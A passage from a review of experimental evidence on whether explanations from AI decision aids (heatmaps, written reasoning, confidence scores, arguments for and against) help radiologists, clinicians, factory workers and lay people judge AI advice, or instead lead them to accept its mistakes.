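- They adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right. The advantage over the bare diagnosis remained significant, with odds of a correct answer about 1.65 times as high.
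- They adjusted for the radiologists' experience, expertise and IT skills. The advantage over the bare diagnosis was no longer significant at the usual threshold (P = 0.081). The paper prints the same result, 7.0 points, for two different comparisons, so the exact size is unclear.
- They adjusted for the time radiologists took and the length of the texts. The advantage over the bare diagnosis shrank to about 2.5 points.
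- They kept only the cases where all three kinds of advice were right, or all three were wrong, in both diagnosis and explanation. Radiologists scored 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, 94.0% with reasoning and 95.8% with the list of five, and reasoning no longer had a significant effect.

The last comparison is the fairest to the bare diagnosis, but judging from the percentages, it appears to have included only eight of the 20 cases. The researchers note that it also leaves out cases where the AI's advice could have made the most difference. Together, these analyses suggest that the reasoning may have helped radiologists a little, but by much less than 12 points. The 12-point figure compares reasoning plus diagnosis with no AI, as the Prescience results did.

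The list of five diagnoses did badly for a different reason. Its first suggestion was wrong in seven cases, and radiologists accepted it 63% to 80% of the time in those cases, although the correct diagnosis was second on the list in three of them. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list makes people less likely to think of diagnoses that are not on it, but that can't explain why radiologists didn't choose the correct second suggestion. The comparison between formats is also imperfect, because GPT-4 made more mistakes with the list, and some of them may have been harder to spot.

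### Why written reasons persuade

Xu and colleagues offer an explanation for the effect on lay people. Viewers have to work out for themselves what the colours in a heatmap mean, and they have to compare similar images one by one. Text connects what is visible to a conclusion for them. It may also change what they see. Someone who has just read that a mole has an irregular border will probably look at the border and find it irregular.

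Two of the experiments suggest that the quality of a text explanation matters less than it should. In one, dermatologists rated the explanations shown to lay people and judged some of the text accompanying correct diagnoses to be poor. Lay people who saw this text still gained about 11 points more than those who saw poor heatmaps. In the chest X-ray study, when correct advice came with a poor explanation, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heatmaps. Accepting advice on the basis of a poor explanation improves accuracy when the advice is correct but does harm when it is wrong.

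When participants in the X-ray study correctly disagreed with the AI, they found less accurate heatmaps more useful, presumably because a bright patch in the wrong place revealed the mistake. Kayser and colleagues did not find this pattern with text explanations, perhaps because an incorrect sentence can be as fluent as a correct one.

People's opinions of the text are therefore a poor guide to its value. Participants in the X-ray study rated text best on all five qualities in the questionnaire. The radiologists found all three kinds of advice about equally helpful, but did considerably better with one of them.

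The researchers split the X-ray results by type of explanation, quality of explanation and whether the advice was right, and several of the differences are no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The finding that text explanations encourage overreliance is more credible because lay people in Xu's experiment showed the same tendency on a different task.

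### How far the three experiments disagree

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when the effect of the text is separated from other factors. The primary care physicians' smaller gain with written reasons could be due to chance, and the radiologists' larger gain came partly from better advice. The table compares how much more advice people accepted when they read text. The X-ray study's figures are estimates from its overall agreement rates, and the radiologists' figures combine the published rates across cases.

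| Readers | Text compared with | Change in right advice accepted | Change in wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people, moles | Prediction alone | +4.8 points | +6.5 points |
| Doctors and students, X-rays | Displays that included a heatmap | about +2 | about +7 |
| Radiologists, CT and MRI | Bare diagnosis | +3.5 | +2 |
| Primary care physicians, skin | Prediction alone | −10 | Unknown |

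In three of the four groups, text explanations made people accept both right and wrong advice somewhat more often. The increase for wrong advice was larger among the lay people and the X-ray readers, who were not specialists in the task, than among the radiologists. This fits the idea that specialist knowledge protects against persuasive text. But the radiologists' differences could be due to chance, and the primary care physicians don't fit the pattern. They may have accepted right advice less often when they read the explanations (the interval runs from 22 points less to 2 points more).

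Differences between the tasks could matter as much as expertise. In the X-ray study, participants saw a finding suggested by the AI and said whether it was present, so the suggestion had already framed the question. The radiologists and primary care physicians had to write their own diagnosis, which may have made them think about the case before accepting any suggestion. The radiologists also had a description of the patient's symptoms, so they could check whether the reasoning fitted the history as well as the scan.

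The explanations also failed in different ways. Whenever GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning led to a wrong diagnosis, the reasoning was wrong too, so a careful radiologist could spot an error in it. In the X-ray study, explanations of incorrect findings were usually much less accurate than those of correct ones, but some were comparatively accurate, and those misled people most. GPT-4V had to justify whatever label it was given, which encouraged text that described the photograph accurately but got the disease wrong.

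An experiment could test these possibilities by varying only the text that accompanies each diagnosis. Some physicians would read reasoning that led to the diagnosis, others a justification written after it, and others a placebo, like the random features shown to the fraud analysts. The placebo could be reasons taken from another patient with the same diagnosis.

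## How the cases compare with each other and with the pooled reviews

The nine cases used different tasks and scoring, so the table is a better guide to the direction of each effect than to its size. Changes are relative to showing experts only the AI's prediction. "Unclear" means chance could explain the difference, and a dash means the study has no usable comparison. Two cases have two rows each because they involved separate experiments with different experts.

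| Users | Explanation | Prediction-only condition | Accuracy | Overreliance | Time | Trust or confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 fraud analysts | Feature attribution | Yes | No clear change | – | 14–16 seconds slower with two of three methods | More confident |
| 139 people with security knowledge | Reasons for blocking a domain | Yes | No change | – | – | No rise; lower among those with domain knowledge |
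| 11 data scientists | Feature charts | No | Found 2.5 of 6 problems | – | – | Confident (5.6 of 7), but no comparison |
| 457 hospital clinicians | Heatmap | Yes | +1.5 points (sound model), +2.3 (biased model), both unclear | No clear change | – | – |
| 86 intensive care doctors | Five measurements typical of the patient's group | Yes | No agreed right answer | – | 79 to 83 seconds | Usefulness rated about 2 of 5 |
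| 87 optometrists | SHAP or scorecard | Yes | No gain | Higher with SHAP | – | – |
| 116 clinicians, mostly dermatologists | Named skin features | Yes | +0.9 points, unclear (+2.8 in a second study) | +4.8 points, unclear | – | Trust up 0.3 of 10 |
| 48 factory workers | Heatmap | Yes | +7.7 points | −10.5 points | No change | – |
| 113 radiologists, chest X-rays | Heatmap | Yes | +4.7 points | +6.9 points, unclear | No change | – |
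| 153 primary care physicians | Written reasons | Yes | −8.1 points, unclear | – | – | Confidence matched accuracy better |
| 101 radiologists, CT and MRI | Step-by-step reasoning | Nearly | +7.2 points, partly from better advice | No clear change | – | Rated about as helpful as other advice |

The factory workers and the radiologists looking for lung lesions showed the clearest gains. No group in the table clearly became less accurate, although the optometrists at Moorfields did worse with an overlay on retinal scans than with the AI's diagnosis alone.

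The columns for overreliance and time have the most gaps, and the overreliance figures are often based on very few wrong predictions. Single experiments of this size can easily miss an effect or exaggerate one, which is the main reason to look at pooled results.

### Meta-analyses

A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. To put different tasks on one scale, it usually expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, like the Cohen's d in the second melanoma study. Again, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

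Schemmer and colleagues published an early meta-analysis of explainable AI in 2022. It covered 44 studies from nine papers, according to *Explain To Decide* (2023), and found explanations more effective for text than for tables of data. The estimated effect of adding explanations to the AI's prediction was small and not statistically significant.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) repeated the analysis with three times as many papers. It pooled 33 studies from 27 papers, all on tasks where each decision is either right or wrong. People who had AI predictions with explanations did better than people with no AI by 0.52 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76), but better than people who had only the predictions by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16).

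If individual accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect size of 0.09 would mean that explanations raised accuracy by 0.9 points on average. A randomly chosen person with explanations would do better than a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

Even that estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from flaws such as unclear randomisation or dropping participants after the experiment had begun. The added benefit was 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 in those at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (−0.01 to 0.15). Only four of the 33 studies were at high risk, so the 0.28 is uncertain, but the benefit rises with the risk of bias, as we would expect if weak methods inflate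 the results.

The type of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attribution added 0.11, similar past cases added 0.07, and "what if" explanations had almost no effect (−0.02). The intervals for the last two are wide (about ±0.2), so one type could still be moderately better than another.

Explanations seem to have a similar, very small effect in most of the experiments Haag pooled, with a few exceptions. The factory result looks like one of them. About half of the variation between the 68 comparisons was more than chance would produce, but when Haag removed five unusual results, that share fell to 15% and the average barely changed. This is some evidence that the near-zero average does not hide large benefits in some settings and large harms in others.

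This meta-analysis overlaps little with the nine cases. It excludes experiments in which the same people worked with several kinds of support, which rules out the fraud, intensive care, glaucoma and dermatology studies. The meta-analysis and the cases mostly agree, and their agreement is more informative because they draw on largely different data.

### Two analyses that seem to disagree

In a broader review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result, and they suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations.

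Their update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), seems to point the other way. It used AI agents to search for and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People gained more from using AI over working alone in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (P = 0.002).

Neither finding isolates the effect of an explanation, because both analyses compare experiments that included explanations with others that did not, and these may also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. For example, a language model may give better answers when it writes out its reasoning, as GPT-4 did for the radiologists. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the 2026 result as exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they tested. Haag's estimate is better evidence of the effect of explanations because each of his comparisons comes from within a single experiment.

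### Positive counts in medical imaging

Reviews of studies with clinicians give a much more favourable impression. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations. Of the 34 that explicitly measured decisions, 23 reported an improvement. Of the 33 that explicitly measured trust, 24 reported an increase.

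These counts give every study equal weight, although the number of evaluators ranged from one to 118, with a median of ten. A more serious problem is that the review accepts either AI without an explanation or no AI at all as the baseline for decisions. Its main text does not report how many of the 23 positive studies used each baseline, so we can't treat all 23 as findings in favour of explanations.

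At least one of the studies that the review lists as positive mostly shows a benefit from predictions rather than explanations. In that study, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The prediction accounts for 5.2 of the 6 points gained, and the heatmap's 0.8 points were not significant. Of the decisions that the neurosurgeons changed because of the explanation, 31% changed for the worse.

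The eight studies that the review rates at low risk of bias are also less encouraging than its totals. Three of them measured clinicians' diagnoses. One is the neurosurgeons' study. In another, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer became less accurate as the AI's explanations became more detailed. In the third, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and heatmaps for chest X-rays during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses.

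Ud Din and colleagues conclude that similar cases and clinical concepts are more promising than heatmaps. That may be right, but the 118 participants in their strongest study of example-based explanations were not medical experts. The study also compared altered images with heatmaps, not with predictions without explanations. Haag's pooled results don't show an advantage for examples.

The evidence on trust is mixed, and the effect of an explanation appears to depend on its quality. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) starts from the position that clinicians need enough trust to use AI but not so much that they defer to it when it is wrong. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* summarises that review as finding that explanations raised trust when they were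 clear, concise and clinically relevant, and had no effect or lowered trust when they were confusing or unsuited to the task.

But a clear and relevant explanation can accompany a wrong prediction, so we can't tell from this pattern whether trust rose in the cases where the AI was right. Only six of the 51 imaging studies explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept the AI's mistakes. Two found that they did, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

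### Confidence without accuracy

An experiment on energy forecasting suggests how a well-written explanation could raise confidence without improving decisions. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used a model that predicts a French household's weekly electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turned the SHAP values for each forecast into a short written explanation. In an earlier study by the same group, explanations like these scored more than 4 out of 5 for quality.

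In this experiment, the same two language models stood in for human readers. Their main task was to judge the size of the forecast's error. They were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and the model's performance figures, and 39.2% of the time when they also had the written explanation.

A placebo test then compared real explanations with ones written for a different week.

| Reader saw | Correct | Confidence (1–5) |
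|---|---|---|
| Data and SHAP values only | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Explanation of this week's forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Explanation of another week's forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. Confidence rose with the real explanation and almost as much with the mismatched one, though the smaller rise was not quite statistically significant. The fraud analysts were less easily misled, since their confidence fell back when the listed features were random or irrelevant.

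The explanations did the most damage when Lukassen and colleagues tampered with the household's past consumption data to make the forecasts unreliable. Readers flagged 30% of these forecasts without written explanations, but only 15% with them. With explanations, they also approved slightly more of the sound forecasts (98.3% compared with 95%). At these rates, explanations would increase the total number of correct verdicts only if more than about 82% of forecasts were sound.

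Some similar evidence comes from people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted a language model's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Language models may not respond to text as people do, so results from artificial readers call for caution. In the same study, a language model given this task matched people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time, when guessing would match about half.

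### Can the expert check the reason?

Whether experts could use the explanation to check the prediction best explains why the cases differ. Factory workers and eye specialists could check a marked spot at a glance. The glaucoma optometrists and the fraud analysts could confirm the listed factors, but could not tell from them whether the prediction was right.

This would also explain why Haag found no effect of explanation type, since the average for each type combines tasks where checking is easy with tasks where it is not.

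The user's own knowledge also matters. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which online workers did different tasks with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People who classified birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so together they did better than either did alone. People who looked for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all the AI's answers. The suggested reason is that people who know a subject also know when to overrule the AI.

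But experts' knowledge is not always enough to make explanations helpful. The Moorfields optometrists were better than their AI, yet they became less accurate with its help, especially when they saw the overlay. The radiologists checking for lung lesions also don't fully fit the idea that explanations help when experts can check them, because their gain came from healthy X-rays, where the heatmap had no lesion to mark. That idea is a good working rule, but the factory experiment is still its only strong test among professionals.

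### How often and how visibly the AI errs

Explanations often make people accept more of the AI's advice, whether or not it is right. Bansal, Wu and colleagues showed this in a 2021 experiment with lay participants recruited online, a result noted by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. If this is the main effect of explanations, they should help most when the AI is seldom wrong.

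The experiments with professionals roughly follow that pattern.

| Experiment | AI's accuracy | Change in accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | 95.6% | +7.7 points |
| Dermatologists, 2025 study | 86.5% | +2.8 |
| Radiologists, lung lesions | 82.2% | +4.7 |
| Dermatologists, 2024 study | 81% | +0.9, unclear |
| Optometrists, glaucoma | 80% | No gain |
| Primary care physicians | 79% | −8.1, unclear |
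| Optometrists, retinal disease | 70% | −7 |

This pattern is suggestive at best, because the table has only seven rows, the figures mix plain and balanced accuracy, and a more accurate AI may also produce better explanations. Greater compliance can't fully explain the pattern, since the factory workers accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes and the Moorfields optometrists accepted less of their AI's advice, both correct and incorrect. The hospital trial also goes against the pattern, since heatmaps helped slightly more with the biased model than with the sound one. Haag could not test the AI's accuracy as a factor because too few studies reported it or the figures were too similar.

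How easy errors are to spot matters separately from how often they occur. The doctors in the simulated intensive care room rejected most of the extreme doses, while the hospital clinicians often accepted the biased model's less obvious mistakes. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations make errors easier to spot. Their 218 online participants, who did not have to be recruitment professionals, read the CVs of six job applicants and saw an AI's score for each, which was 40% too low for three of them.

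Participants moved further from the wrong scores than from the right ones, so they noticed a problem. But those who saw explanations stayed closer to the wrong scores than those who didn't. Explanations made little difference when the scores were right. Participants already had the evidence they needed in the CVs, and the explanations seem to have given them a reason to doubt their own reading of it.

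### What reading the explanation costs

An explanation takes time to read, so a busy expert may reasonably skip it. The fraud analysts spent longer on each payment with TreeSHAP, which would mean reviewing about a fifth fewer payments an hour, with no measurable reduction in losses.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain from getting it right, so an explanation should reduce overreliance only when it makes checking easier than doing the task unaided. Their experiments, in which lay participants solved mazes with a simulated AI, supported this. Participants overrelied on the AI less often when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check. They also did so less often when correct answers earned more money.

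The professional cases are broadly consistent with the argument. The factory workers and the eye specialists had marks that were easy to check, and using them took no extra time. The clinicians who became less accurate as breast cancer explanations grew more detailed also found those explanations harder to understand. However, an explanation that takes more time and effort can still be useful. The radiologists' advantage from step-by-step reasoning shrank when the researchers adjusted for time spent and length of text, so some of the advantage may have come from reading more and thinking for longer.

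These studies make it hard to separate how long an explanation takes to read from how easy it is to check. A box is quick to read largely because it is easy to check. An experiment could separate the two by giving experts the same explanation under generous and tight time limits. If reading time is the deciding factor, experts with plenty of time should benefit from explanations that hurried experts ignore.

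### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways of making people think before they accept an explained recommendation. One was to have them decide before seeing the AI's answer. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding as showing that committing to a judgment first reduces overreliance and can improve the combined result even when explanations are available. The participants in the 2021 study were lay people, and they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

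Whether experts made their own judgment before seeing the AI's doesn't explain which professional cases succeeded. The factory workers and the radiologists looking for lung lesions saw the AI's score from the start and still gained from heatmaps. When Xu and colleagues varied the order for physicians and lay people, final accuracy was about the same either way. The results from the simulated intensive care room are more encouraging, since doctors there chose a dose first and then caught most of the dangerous doses. But all of them judged first, so we can't tell how much that helped.

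Making people more sceptical may also lead them to reject correct advice. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Bo and colleagues of several measures to improve reliance on language models. The measures reduced overreliance but did not improve appropriate reliance, which also counts the correct advice that people accept. Showing explanations only when users request them may not even reduce overreliance. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, report that this approach did not significantly reduce it with any type of explanation in an earlier experiment on screening job candidates.

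Whether professionals should record their own judgment before seeing the AI's suggestion depends on how often they have a useful opinion at that point. Intensive care doctors choosing a dose usually have one. The primary care physicians diagnosing skin diseases seldom did, so their first judgment gave them little protection against a wrong suggestion.

### Confidence scores and known limits

Showing users the AI's confidence might be a simpler way to alert them when it may be wrong. Cau and Spano reanalysed two experiments in which 242 lay participants approved loans or screened job candidates with an AI. When the AI was right, the odds that the participant also decided correctly were 2.8 times as high if the AI reported high confidence instead of low. The odds were about 1.5 times as high with a feature-attribution explanation as with a summary of the model's general rules.

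This suggests that people pay more attention to confidence than to the kind of explanation they get. But every participant saw the confidence score, so the experiments do not show what would have happened without it. Cases where the AI was confident may also have been easier for people.

When the AI was wrong and unsure, feature attribution made participants who enjoy effortful thinking more likely to copy its answer and other participants less likely to. This result comes from only 133 decisions, so it needs repeating before anyone designs explanations around personality.

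In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, described by Palod and colleagues, confidence scores calibrated people's trust but did not make their decisions more accurate. Suppose an AI reports 80% confidence in each of ten cases and is wrong in two. The user correctly learns to expect two mistakes, but because all ten scores are the same, she needs other knowledge to find them. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis also found that showing confidence made no significant difference to performance.

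A confidence score can still help an organisation decide which cases to check more closely. On the chest X-rays from Hanoi, the model's confidence separated right findings from wrong ones better than the placement of its heatmaps did. A hospital could send the findings with the lowest confidence to a second reader without relying on each clinician to interpret the score. However, many wrong findings had high confidence, so this would not catch them all.

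A tool could also show users how accurate the AI has been on similar past cases. The fraud analysts asked for something like this, and it would give professionals information that an explanation of a single output leaves out. In the experiment with birds and hotel reviews, some participants saw a description of the AI's accuracy on the type of case in front of them. Vaccaro and colleagues report only the combined results, which don't isolate what the descriptions added.

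Some evidence supports telling people about a model's weaknesses in advance. Ventura and colleagues showed 418 lay people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heatmap. Before they began, one group learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's output. This group's trust in individual predictions matched the AI's performance better. Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

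The set of lesions people saw affected calibration much more than the warning did. This may be partly arithmetic. If everyone trusts the AI at 75 out of 100, people who happen to see a set where it is 73% accurate will look well calibrated, and people who see a set where it is 53% accurate will not, even though they all behaved the same way. The study also had no group without the heatmap and scores, so it shows the value of adding a warning to an explanation, but not of replacing the explanation with a warning.

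### Arguments for and against an answer

A one-sided explanation supports the AI's answer even when that answer is wrong. An obvious remedy is to present the case against the answer too. Palod and colleagues tested this with high school graduates, about 25 in each group. Each participant judged four right and four wrong answers from a language model to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. The problems came from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, so participants could follow the arguments but seldom solve the problems themselves. The table's rates for wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

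| Participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |

People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides, which also led them to accept right answers more often. Seeing the model's full reasoning led to the same overall accuracy, but people accepted right answers much more often and wrong ones slightly more often.

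Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative, and increase false trust. Their figures don't support this very well. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and it was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw only the answer. It was 41.9% to 43.9% among those who also saw the reasoning, its summary or a one-sided argument, and 40.9% among those who saw both sides. Every kind of explanation seems to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones a little better. But the groups were so small that even the largest gain in accuracy, 6.6 points, could be due to chance.

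The best type of explanation also depends on how often the AI is right. The model in this experiment was right only half the time, which favours explanations that make people more sceptical. If it were right 80% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, they would judge about 70% of answers correctly with the full reasoning and 65% with arguments on both sides. An organisation with a reliable AI might lose accuracy by adding counterarguments, though that could be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

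Results from small studies with clinicians are consistent with the students' results. Ud Din and colleagues describe one in which ten clinicians made more accurate diagnoses, and had better-calibrated trust, when they saw contrasting explanations with evidence for and against a diagnosis than when they saw a single prediction. In another, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of an explanation of the AI's answer, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, with specialists gaining most. Both designs give experts material to compare and leave more of the judgment to them. This suits experts who can tell a strong argument or a close match from a weak one, but it may not suit the optometrists or primary care physicians who had much less expertise than their AI.
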